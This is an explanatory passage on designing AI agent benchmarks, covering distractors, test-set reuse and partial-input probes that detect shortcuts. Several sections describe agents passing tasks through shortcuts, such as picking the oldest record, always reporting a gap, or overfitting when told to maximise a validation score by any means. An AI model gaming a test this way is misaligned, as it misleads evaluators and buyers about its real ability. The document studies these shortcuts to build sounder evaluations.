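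Tallam warns that a system could do well "through template learning", by memorising which evidence each template hides. An agent that had learned to expect a missing annex whenever a task mentions liability could name the annex without noticing that it was missing. Tallam does not report that any model did this. The different templates and variants reduce the risk, but Tallam acknowledges that they do not remove it, and recommends varying the wording, evidence arrangements and scenarios more.

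An even simpler shortcut is to always report a gap. The agent lacks evidence it needs in 58 of the 72 tasks, so an agent that did this would be right about completeness 81% of the time. It would also score perfectly on Tallam's headline measure, how often an agent presents an incomplete answer as complete. The separate scores for the answer and for the description of the gap would reveal the shortcut, so readers need those scores as well as the headline measure.

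### Evidence that reusing a test set often does little harm

A serious objection to this argument is that researchers have tuned image classifiers against the same test pictures for years, and this seems to have done far less damage than statistical theory allows for. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labelled pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models ranked in almost the same order, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

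The researchers divide such a drop into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the part of the drop in accuracy due to tuning on the particular pictures in the old test, and the distribution gap is the part due to a systematic difference between the old and new pictures. Sampling error could explain only a point or two, since the new ImageNet test had 10,000 pictures. If the adaptivity gap were large, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because their developers had more chances to tune against the old test. But the more accurate later models generally lost less, so Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the new pictures being slightly harder.

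*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into two parts, one that gives teams their scores throughout the contest and one that decides the winner. Some contests had as many as 35,000 entries, yet scores on the two parts mostly agreed, and any overfitting among the top entries was typically less than one percentage point. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both studies as surprising evidence that heavy reuse had not been the problem many feared.

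AI agents that do machine learning research can try hundreds of ideas, which might make them overfit more. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had such agents search for good models on eight datasets and gave them a validation set score after each attempt. Whenever an agent reached a new best score, another agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent with no access to the validation set then tried to rebuild the model from the summary. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model matched the original score to within 5%.

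A summary that short cannot hold the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so the strategies must have consisted mostly of methods that also work on new data. Bertran and colleagues also tried to make this explanation fail by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. Many of these agents overfitted, and new agents working from short summaries could not reproduce their inflated scores.

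A standard result in statistics supports the argument. Suppose someone lists M possible strategies before seeing the validation data. With probability 1 − δ, every strategy's score on n validation examples will be within

√[ln(2M ÷ δ) ÷ 2n]

of its true score on the population that the examples came from. A short description keeps M small, and therefore keeps the margin small.

### New tasks from the old recipe

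Suppose the very short description "pick the oldest record" is on a list of 1,000 simple rules that somebody wrote before seeing the invoice benchmark. With 400 tasks and δ = 0.05, the margin is 11.5 points. The rule passes all 400 tasks, so it should pass at least 88% of new tasks from the same source. This is correct, but it doesn't reassure a buyer, because the formula does not cover the fifth organisation, where the newest record is the right one. Bertran and colleagues assume that the validation examples and the population have the same distribution.

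A shortcut that works across a whole benchmark, including held-out tasks, therefore need not produce an adaptivity gap. Roelofs and colleagues could not have detected such a shortcut, because a random split gives both parts of a test set the same patterns, and they say their study does not cover changes in distribution. Jia and Liang's retrained model would have passed a random-split check, because it scored 70.4 on paragraphs that were not in its training data.

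The studies of test reuse also give some reason to worry about changes in distribution. Recht and colleagues carefully copied the original procedure to build a new test set, but the best ImageNet model's accuracy still fell from 83% to 72%. They could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new pictures, which suggests that small decisions about what goes into a test can matter a lot. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that changes in distribution may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

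Workflow benchmarks also lack some of Kaggle contests' protection against overfitting through reuse. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples as a safeguard, while AutomationBench has 657 private tasks and EnterpriseOps-Gym has 1,150 in all. One of the few contests in which the top entries' scores diverged substantially had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Hundreds of tasks from four organisations have a similar weakness because they also come from few sources.

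A buyer also can't assume that the best system on the benchmark will stay the best. ImageNet models kept their ranking when researchers repeated the original procedure to build a new test set, but Wang and Bansal's two distractor-trained models switched places when the distractors changed. A partial-input probe, which is a model tested with the essential part of the task removed, might reveal the date pattern in the invoice benchmark before release.

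## Building distractors that test the intended skill

Random creation dates would stop an agent from passing the invented invoice benchmark by picking the oldest record. But every decoy would still be a copy of the right record with one detail changed, so the benchmark would test little more than whether an agent can spot a wrong digit. Clerks who approve real invoices make other mistakes, such as paying a sister company with nearly the same name, following last year's payment policy or paying the same invoice twice. The builder has to decide which of these mistakes to cover before making any distractors.

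### Choosing a real mistake for each distractor

A useful distractor invites a mistake someone could make at work, but the agent can find a fact that rules it out. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must refund a duplicate charge when there are two charges for $49.99. The agent has to look up the charge it is about to refund, because the other charge's record cannot show that this one qualifies.

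The grader in their benchmark, SafeActBench, logs which record each fact came from. An agent that checks only the other charge fails, even if the refund turns out to be correct. A similar grader for the invoice benchmark would fail an agent that picked the oldest record without opening the invoice, but would miss one that opened the invoice and then picked the oldest record anyway. Lin and colleagues point out that the log records what information an agent had but can't establish what the model relied on.

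Three other benchmarks cover a wider range of mistakes. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) contains 100 imitation tools and tasks involving calendars, email and files. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) contains generated emails from four simulated project teams and questions about them. *DRFLOW* (Khondaker, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to work out the steps of a procedure for a particular person from company documents, emails and chats.

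| Distractor | Example | Mistake it invites | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate tool | A tool for searching email IDs beside one for searching emails | Choosing a tool by its name | Suresh Babu and Iyer |
| Related but wrong tool | "Create event" when the task is to move an event | Adding a second appointment | Suresh Babu and Iyer |
| Premature tool | "Update event" before the agent knows the event's ID | Acting before looking up the event | Suresh Babu and Iyer |
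| Risky tool | "Send email" when the task is to draft a reply | Doing something that is hard to undo | Suresh Babu and Iyer |
| Cross-domain tool | A payments tool in a calendar task | Using a tool that has nothing to do with the task | Suresh Babu and Iyer |
| Routine noise | An out-of-office reply | Treating it as project news | Sutradhar and colleagues |
| Correction chain | An email containing a mistake, followed by a correction | Repeating the mistake | Sutradhar and colleagues |
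| Parallel project | Emails about "Dashboard 2.0" when the question is about the "Reporting Dashboard" | Mixing up two projects | Sutradhar and colleagues |
| Similar procedure | How to move an existing lecturer onto the tenure track, when the user asks how to onboard a new one | Following the wrong procedure | Khondaker and colleagues |

Some distractors are much easier than others to learn to ignore. To move a dentist's appointment, an agent must search for the event before updating it, so "update event" is wrong at the first step and right at the second. An agent can't pass by always avoiding it. A payments tool is never right in a benchmark about calendars, email and files, so an agent could learn to skip every such tool without reading the task. Correction chains have a similar weakness if the last message is always correct, because an agent can learn to trust it. The builder could fix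 this by adding threads in which the last message is a draft or comes from someone without the authority to change the decision.

### Real records, people or a model

Real records are the most convincing source of distractors. The four organisations' supplier files probably contain duplicates, and their clerks will remember some that caused trouble. But the files are confidential, and they may contain too few awkward cases to fill a benchmark.

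People can write distractors from experience, but it takes a lot of time. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 99 scenarios about maintaining machinery such as jet engines and batteries. A small group of specialists spent several hundred hours writing and checking them, without using a language model. Each scenario has two to four distractor tools. The specialists kept the words in each question different from the names of the tools that answer it, so that an agent could not find the right tool by matching keywords.

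Having a language model write distractors is cheaper than writing them by hand. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a model write misleading text for each question in 11 existing tests. For correction chains, Sutradhar and colleagues had a model invent a mistake and a correction around an email already in the simulated mailbox, which ties the distractor to the project.

Distractors generated by a model may share a style that an agent can learn to recognise. Khondaker and colleagues reduce this risk by putting useful facts and distractors through the same process. Software creates a document, inserts the fact or the distractor where it would naturally appear, and fills the rest with realistic but irrelevant text. The invented invoice benchmark lacked this safeguard because only its decoys came from copying software.

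### How many to add and where to put them

An agent that guesses among d decoys and one correct answer succeeds 1 ÷ (d + 1) of the time, so raising d from four to nine cuts its score from 20% to 10%. But adding decoys can change what the task measures.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, tested this with tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Their agents normally see the tools a task needs plus eight distractors. On 150 tasks, the model MiniMax M3 passed 44% with a small, selected set of tools and 36% when shown all 1,168. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the drop could be due to chance. When a search program chose eight tools for the model instead, the pass rate fell to 24%. That score reflects the search program as much as the agent, because the drop came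 largely from the search, which found every tool the agent needed in only 48% of the tasks.

The invoice builder could vary the number of decoys from task to task, including none in some. Running the same task with and without its decoys shows how much difficulty they add.

The builder should draw each record's date, ID number and place in the list at random, using the same procedure for correct records and distractors. Sutradhar and colleagues base each correction chain on an email from two to seven days before the question. Their projects run for 100 days or more, so if the useful emails are spread over the whole period, a model could use an email's date to help guess whether it is a distractor.

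### Confirming that the right answer is unchanged

Sutradhar and colleagues settle every answer before they generate any emails, and add the distractors last. Because a new email can still supply a fact that changes the correct answer, they have a language model check that adding each correction chain or parallel project to the mailbox would leave the answer unchanged.

They approve routine noise automatically, reasoning that it makes no claims about a project's outcome. This seems too lenient, because some of their questions are about who is responsible for a piece of work or what an employee should focus on today, and an out-of-office reply could easily affect either answer.

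A distractor can also accidentally make a question easier. Lee and colleagues filtered out examples where this happened, which removed 2.7% of the data.

Another check is to run a known correct solution through the finished task. All 656 reference solutions for SafeActBench pass its grader. Kamiński and colleagues compared 750 tasks with the recorded runs from which they had built the tasks, and found 104 in which the run did not meet the task's requirements. Agents passed 12% of those tasks and 55% of the others. Without this check, the 104 would have looked unusually difficult, when many may simply have been faulty.

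A reference solution shows that the intended answer still passes, but not that it is the only right answer. Suppose a decoy supplier record differs from the right one only in its telephone number, and the invoice doesn't show one. The reference solution passes, yet a careful clerk could defend either record. The builder should give the finished task to someone who has not seen the answer, then ask whether any decoy would also have been acceptable.

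Li and colleagues had a specialist complete every scenario before release. They also measured how closely a language model's ratings of 30 scenarios matched specialists' ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Specialists agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.82, depending on what they were rating. The model agreed with them at only 0.61 overall, and at 0.58 on whether a scenario was solvable and suitably difficult. A model can screen thousands of distractors, but these figures are a good reason to have people check at least a sample.

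### How much distractors lower scores

Removing the distractor tools from PHMForge raised completion by 12.4 percentage points for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, or about a dozen scenarios if the comparison used all 99. When a distractor tool caused a failure, the agent had usually reacted to a word in the question, for example by loading weather data whenever the question mentioned "environmental conditions". Removing the distractors also shortened the list of tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing plausible tools and how much from having fewer tools.

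Lee and colleagues measured how similar each distractor was to its question and sorted the pairs into five bands. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer. But the bands mix random documents, random chat logs and text that a model wrote to mislead. The most similar band probably consists largely of the misleading text, so similarity may not be the only cause.

Their results on two sets of customer service tasks from TauBench show that similarity is an unreliable guide to difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as follows:

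| Tasks | No distractor | Random document | Random chat log | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Airline | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |

The misleading text was the most damaging distractor for all seven models on the retail tasks, but for only two on the airline tasks. A builder who tested the distractors only on retail tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about airline tasks. The harness also matters, because giving models tools such as search and a calculator improved their results without distractors but worsened them with distractors.

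Khondaker and colleagues found that ordinary distractors, realistic documents unrelated to the task, attracted little attention. They then added files from two similar cases to each task, and their agent's F1 score, averaged over four models, fell from 57.9 to 43.9. F1 combines the share of the right steps that the agent found with the share of its own steps that were right. In a sample of 20 tasks, 27% of the agent's citations pointed to the similar cases and 2% to ordinary distractors. When a user asked how to dispute a duplicate charge, the first step in one answer was to log another customer's dispute about an upgrade.

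The other customer's files supported what the agent had written, so a grader that only checked citations would have missed the mistake. An invoice grader could fail in the same way if it checked that a payment matched some supplier record without checking that this was the right record.

Kamiński and colleagues found no such effect. Across five models and 350 tasks, accuracy stayed level as they raised the share of look-alikes among the distractor tools from none to all. They then compared six ways of choosing distractors on two models. Before this test, they registered a prediction that tools with similar descriptions would cause at least 15 percentage points more calls to the wrong server (the program that provides a tool) than random tools would, but the difference was 0.6 points. Accuracy was between 55% and 61% with every kind of distractor, although 350 tasks may be too few to detect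 an effect of a few points.

The difference in settings may explain the conflict. DynamicMCPBench scores agents on recorded runs, and a call that isn't in the recording normally returns an error. An agent that tries a look-alike can therefore see the mistake at once and try another tool, with no penalty for the extra call unless the task forbids it. Each tool's full name also includes its server, which helps distinguish tools with the same name. In DRFlow, the wrong customer's file looks complete, so the agent gets no sign of the mistake. Choosing the wrong supplier record is closer to this case, because the payment goes through. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that a distractor does more harm when the mistake produces a believable result.

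Builders can also misjudge the difficulty of whole groups of tasks. Kamiński and colleagues designed some tasks around a tempting decoy or several tools with the same name, and these were among the easiest, with a pass rate of about 40%. Agents passed only about 14% of the tasks that required them to choose between servers or use one tool's output in another. Builders should therefore run several agents with and without each kind of distractor and publish the difference, instead of calling the distractors "hard".

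### Distractors that only current models fall for

Once builders can measure difficulty, they may be tempted to keep whichever distractors the best models fail on, much as Shepard and Salimans made AutomationBench harder by experimenting with what was difficult for current models. This keeps scores low, but the benchmark ends up testing for the weaknesses of one generation of models.

Suppose today's agents often miss a swapped digit in a bank account number but nearly always notice an outdated payment policy. Someone building an invoice benchmark therefore keeps the swapped digits and discards the outdated policies. The next generation of agents compares numbers perfectly and scores close to 100%. The score doesn't show whether these agents still notice outdated policies, which might matter far more to a company.

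Luck makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent fails any draft task 30% of the time, purely by chance, and the builder keeps only the drafts it failed. The agent would pass about 70% of them if it tried again. A later model with the same ability would therefore seem to have improved from 0% to about 70%.

A distractor that no current agent falls for cannot help rank them, but it can still show that a new model has become worse at something earlier models did well. It is safer to choose kinds of distractor by how often the mistake happens at work and how much it costs, and to measure their difficulty afterwards. Clerks and auditors can supply the frequency and cost, which do not depend on which models are current.

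### Several recipes, with one in reserve

Even well-chosen mistakes will leave a pattern if the builder makes all the distractors the same way. Using several recipes, meaning separate methods for making and placing distractors, makes it less likely that one rule will work throughout. The invoice builder might use four:

| Recipe | How the builder makes the distractors | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
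| Altered copies | Software copies a supplier record and changes one detail | Public tasks and final test |
| Real duplicates | The builder takes duplicates from supplier files and replaces the confidential details | Public tasks and final test |
| Policy conflicts | A language model writes draft and outdated payment policies | Public tasks and final test |
| Clerks' mistakes | Payment clerks reconstruct cases they once got wrong | Final test only |

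Giving the same prompt to four language models can reduce the influence of any one model, although the four recipes would not be independent because all the models would follow the same instructions. Kamiński and colleagues had several families of models write their tasks, with no family contributing more than 18%. On average, models did only 0.5 points better on tasks from their own family. But GLM-5.1 passed 72% of the tasks that GLM models had written and 46% of the rest, and it dropped from second place to third when the researchers removed the GLM tasks. Those tasks may have been easier for every model, but the researchers could not have checked this if one family had written the whole benchmark.

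For each task, the builder should draw the recipe, the number of distractors and their positions at random. Wang and Bansal's model, which was trained with varied positions and fake answers, kept its accuracy when the distractors moved. The builder also needs tasks in which the usual distractor is right. For example, the newest supplier record should sometimes be the one to pay and sometimes a decoy, depending on the invoice and the policy. In some tasks no record should match, so that the agent has to withhold payment. SafeActBench has 175 cases of this kind, in which an agent passes only if it completes the necessary checks and then takes no action.

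The builder should keep the reserved recipe, its description and any scores on it from everyone tuning an agent until the final test. This protects better than ordinary held-out tasks do, because an agent that has learned what the altered copies look like is much less likely to recognise a case a clerk reconstructed from memory.

The clerks' cases may be harder than the others, so a lower score on the reserved recipe does not prove that an agent has learned the other recipes' patterns. The builder can check whether they are harder by running an untuned agent on all four recipes before release. The reserved recipe also needs enough tasks to give a useful score. With 100 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ten points either way, before allowing for differences between organisations.

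One reserved recipe can expose an agent that relied on the public recipes, but it is also too small a sample to show how much scores would vary across all the ways of making a plausible wrong record. If the builder can make a second, different people should write it, because clerks in the same office are likely to remember the same mistakes. Once developers have seen detailed results on a reserved recipe, they can tune to it, so the builder will need a new one for the next version.

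## Checking before release whether distractors reveal the answer

Random dates and several recipes make a distractor pattern less likely, but the builder of the invented invoice benchmark can't rule one out by reading the tasks. Each task shows five plausible supplier records, and a pattern such as "the right record is the oldest" shows up only across many tasks. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that people reason about examples one at a time, while models are good at finding recurring patterns. The builder can therefore have a model look for patterns before anyone tunes an agent to the benchmark.

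### How a partial-input probe works

A partial-input probe tries to find the answer without the essential part of the task. In a multiple-choice test, a probe given only the options, without the question, should pick the right one no more often than chance. If it does better, the options must contain clues to the answer.

Feng and colleagues describe four steps. The builder decides which part of the task to hide, hides it in every task, trains a new model on some of the stripped tasks, and tests that model on the rest. The test tasks must be new to the model, or it could have memorised their answers.

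The builder then compares the probe's score with chance and with the same model's score before training. Chance is the score of the best guess that ignores the task's contents. With five equally likely records this is 20%, but if the right action in 30% of tasks were to withhold payment, an agent that always withheld payment would score 30%. If the untrained model beats chance, it is using knowledge or habits it already had. Any further gain after training comes from regularities in the benchmark, which a developer's system could learn too.

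### What a small model learned from answer options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer options of popular tests without showing it the questions. If a test had its own training set, they used that. Otherwise they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half.

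| Test | What it asks | Chance | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU with ten options | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in 285 fields | 10% | 34% |
| HellaSwag | How a short passage continues | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | A corrected subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |

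Two of these tests, TruthfulQA version 2 and GoldenSwag, were meant to fix faults in earlier ones. In the original TruthfulQA, picking the odd one out of four options scored well, so version 2 has only one wrong option per question. GoldenSwag's questions were chosen to fix several faults in HellaSwag, and models prompted with only the options do less well on it than on HellaSwag. But the trained probe did better on GoldenSwag. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the options from MMLU-Pro, it scored 23% with prompting alone and 41% after training. A benchmark builder who prompts a model with only the options, but doesn't train one on them, may therefore miss much of the problem.

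Wrong options seem to reveal the answer more when language models write them. MMLU-Pro's makers had GPT-4 Turbo add wrong options until most questions had ten options in total. Many right answers therefore come from a human exam writer and many wrong ones from a model, and a probe can learn to tell the two apart. In one chemistry question, the nine wrong options have units and the right answer, 0, does not. In a biology question, the right answer is much longer than the other nine options. Chandak and colleagues also tested an imitation of MMLU in which a model wrote every question and option, and the probe scored 61%.

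These comparisons are only suggestive, because the tests also differ in their questions and number of options. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested one possible giveaway more directly. They always picked the option that Wikipedia covers most, without reading the questions, and scored up to 9 points above chance on science exams. When language models wrote new wrong options for the same exams, Wikipedia often covered these about as much as the experts' options. Model-written options are therefore not necessarily worse in every respect, and benchmark builders who use them should measure whether they reveal the answer instead of assuming that they do.

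### Whether models use the shortcut, and whether it matters

A model that can see the whole task may not use a shortcut that a probe has found. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, paired questions that had the same two options but different right answers. A model that ignores the question will pick the same option both times and get one of the pair right, so it can't beat 50%. They made 820 such questions from six tests of common sense and gave them to 12 models, most of which could beat chance on the original tests from the options alone. The models ranked in almost the same order on the paired questions as on the originals. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the prompt.

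This is good evidence that no model ranked highly because of the shortcut, but weaker evidence that no model used it, because the order would also have stayed the same if all 12 had relied on it equally.

A model trained on data with a giveaway doesn't always depend on it. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The second sentence alone often reveals the answer. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained a model on SNLI and a related dataset, then edited 600 examples so that the giveaway pointed to the wrong answer. The model was right 75% to 90% of the time on seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% of the time on the eighth. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*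 (2023) covers more tasks and datasets, and finds that some models rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. Jia and Liang's retrained model relied strongly on one, learning to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph.

A model can also guess the answer from the options alone in ways that do little harm. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which has nothing to do with the skill being tested. But it might instead notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer it correctly.

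BenchMarker checks whether models that answer correctly without seeing the question have inferred it or used a harmful shortcut. Three language models pick an answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. Another model judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The tool reports a harmful shortcut only when the models choose the right answer but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options, but BenchMarker counted only 6% as harmful. Removing the questions with harmful shortcuts from 12 tests did not change the ranking of ten models.

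The 6% may be too low. BenchMarker also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model that seems to have inferred a missing question may instead have remembered it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, could not rule this out in a similar experiment, although none of the guessed questions matched the originals word for word.

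The harmless category is also much narrower for a workflow benchmark. Inferring a question about recycling requires some knowledge of recycling, which is what the question tests. The invoice benchmark tests whether an agent compares records with an invoice, so an agent that succeeds without seeing the invoice has nearly always bypassed that skill. One exception is ruling out a record marked "account closed", which is sensible at any company. For each rule a probe finds, a builder can ask whether it would still work in an office whose records the builder did not make.

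### Training a probe on the test set itself

Most benchmarks have no separate training tasks, so a builder has to train the probe on the test set. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend doing this as a check before release. They use their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, to look for questions about images and videos that a model can answer without the visual input.

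The method uses five-fold cross-validation. The researchers split a test at random into five parts, train a text-only model (Qwen2-7B) on the questions, options and answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been left out once. Each question thus gets a bias score, s(x), from a model that was not trained on it. For multiple choice, s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the right option. For a numerical answer, it measures how close the model's number came. The benchmark's score is the average of s(x) across its questions.

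| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other parts | Gain before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (sizes, distances and layouts in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen because they need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

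VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which had the largest gains, both use questions generated from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 CV-Bench depth questions that mention them. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench are all about 90 centimetres at their longest, so a model can learn their size without watching the video.

MMMU's −0.7 does not rule out shortcuts, since GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, presumably from what it already knew. The gain also depends on the measure. MMMU's was +5.4 when Brown and colleagues counted right answers instead of averaging probabilities. They found that an untrained model scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but that training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions. Testing only the untrained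 model would therefore have made the two look equally safe.

Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but covered different rooms. The model's VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. An ordinary held-out test would have shown only the first gain.

The check took 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. Brown and colleagues also tried a random forest, an older kind of model that combines many decision trees and trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. Someone has to choose its features, such as the average size of each kind of object, but can then see which ones the model used most. Brown and colleagues warn that no feature may depend on the answer to the question being scored. A benchmark builder can check this by shuffling the answers to the held-out questions, which should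 leave all of those questions' features unchanged.

Random splits can also overstate the problem when several questions share a source. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about each room in the same part of the split, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0.

### Removing questions, and what it costs

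Once every question has a bias score, the builder could delete the most biased ones with a procedure that Brown and colleagues call iterative bias pruning. It removes a batch of the questions with the highest scores, trains new probes on the remainder, and repeats until it reaches a limit on removals or no score is above a chosen threshold. The probes must be retrained because deleting questions changes which of the remaining answers a model can predict. If "2" is the answer to most counting questions and the builder deletes nearly all the questions with that answer, "3" may become the best guess.

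The researchers judged the result by the gap between a model's scores with and without vision. They compared each pruned test with one from which they had removed the same number of questions at random. Without that comparison, a builder could mistake the effect of shortening the test for an improvement in its quality.

The debiased version of VSI-Bench that they released did not come from this procedure. They wrote filters by hand for each type of question, and these removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. For the video model trained on similar questions, the results were:

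| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions removed | Gap between scores with and without vision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |
| Automatic pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Random removal | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Automatic pruning across question types | 19.5% | 12.4 |

With the hand-written filters, the model's score without vision fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with vision fell from 57.1 to 48.7. Choosing which questions to remove clearly mattered, but of seven models, only the two with the highest original scores without vision had a much wider gap between the two scores afterwards. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions on which training helped the probe most moved a model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, which is well within the range produced by removing questions at random.

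Filtering changed the mix of questions in the test. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the filtered version as a separate benchmark instead of a replacement. They did not run the Stress-Test on it again, so nobody knows how much a newly trained probe could still learn from it.

### A probe for the invoice benchmark

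Brown and colleagues tried this method only on questions about images and videos, so applying it to workflows extends the published work. The nearest published check on agents is in *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on data analysis. The researchers gave five leading models the tasks without the data files. The models lost 87% of their accuracy on one existing benchmark, but only 41% and 44% on two others. Nie and colleagues then dropped every task that at least three of the five models could solve without the files, which removes tasks whose answers models already know or can guess. But they didn't train the models on the tasks without files, so the check can't find patterns that a system might pick up through tuning.

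Suppose the builder of the invented invoice benchmark has randomised the creation dates. Half of the 400 tasks now have altered copies of the right record as decoys, and the other half have real duplicates from supplier files. To make the probe, the builder hides the request, the invoice and the payment policy, leaving only the five records, in random order, as answer options. The builder trains a small model on 320 of the tasks and has it pick a record in each of the other 80, then repeats this with a different 80 each time until all 400 have been tested.

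The untrained model picks the right record 21% of the time, close to the chance rate of 20%. The trained probe picks it in 240 of the 400 tasks (60%). This is too far above chance to be luck, because a random guesser's score on 400 tasks has a standard error of only 2 percentage points.

The altered-copy recipe reveals the answer. The probe passed all 200 tasks with altered copies, but only 40 of the 200 with real duplicates, which is what guessing would achieve. Each altered copy differs from the right record in one detail, but any two copies differ from each other in two, so the right record is the one most like all the others. Randomising the dates did not change this. An agent that learned to pick the record most like the others would score 60% on the benchmark without opening an invoice.

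The builder should also train the probe on three organisations and test it on the fourth. If it still scores about 60%, the pattern comes from the builder's software and will also be in the held-out tasks. If the score drops to 20%, the probe probably learned one organisation's way of keeping records.

This approach works when the task is essentially to choose among records, tools or documents. It's harder to apply to a task such as writing a note to a colleague, which has no list of options.

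### Repairing the tasks and testing again

Rewriting faulty tasks is practical when there are only a few. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repaired a question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. The right answer, a car engine, was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen, and a model shown only the options had picked it for that reason. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer picked the right answer from the options alone.

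Using a language model for the rewriting is risky. BenchMarker reports that when three models rewrote TruthfulQA questions to correct writing errors, between 56% and 68% of the results contained a new error. It also reports that MMLU-Pro's extra options introduced new faults. The share of questions with an implausible wrong option rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%.

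When the fault is in the recipe, as in the invoice benchmark, it is better to fix the recipe and regenerate the tasks. The builder could start from a supplier record that will not appear in the task, make five altered copies of it, choose one at random as the right record, and write an invoice to match it. All five records then resemble one another equally.

A stronger version is based on Balepur and Rudinger's pairs. The builder writes five invoices for the same five records, one to match each, and includes all five tasks in the benchmark. Any fixed rule that uses only the records will pick the same record in all five tasks, so it will pass exactly one. However, 400 tasks would then contain only 80 different sets of records, so they would provide less information than 400 unrelated tasks. The builder must also keep each group of five tasks together when splitting the benchmark for the probe,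 because a probe trained on four of them could solve the fifth by elimination.

Deleting tasks is the simplest repair, but it often does the most damage to the benchmark. Deleting all 200 tasks with altered copies would reduce the probe's accuracy to chance, but the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent notices a wrong digit in a bank account number. Deleting every task the probe passed would be worse, because it would also remove the 40 that the probe got right by luck. The old probe would then score 0% on the remaining 160 tasks, but only because the builder had kept the ones it failed.

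After any repair, the builder has to train a new probe from scratch on the changed benchmark. The probe should score close to 20% overall and within each recipe. An untuned agent should also attempt the repaired tasks with the invoice and policy restored, to check that the tasks haven't become impossible or much easier.

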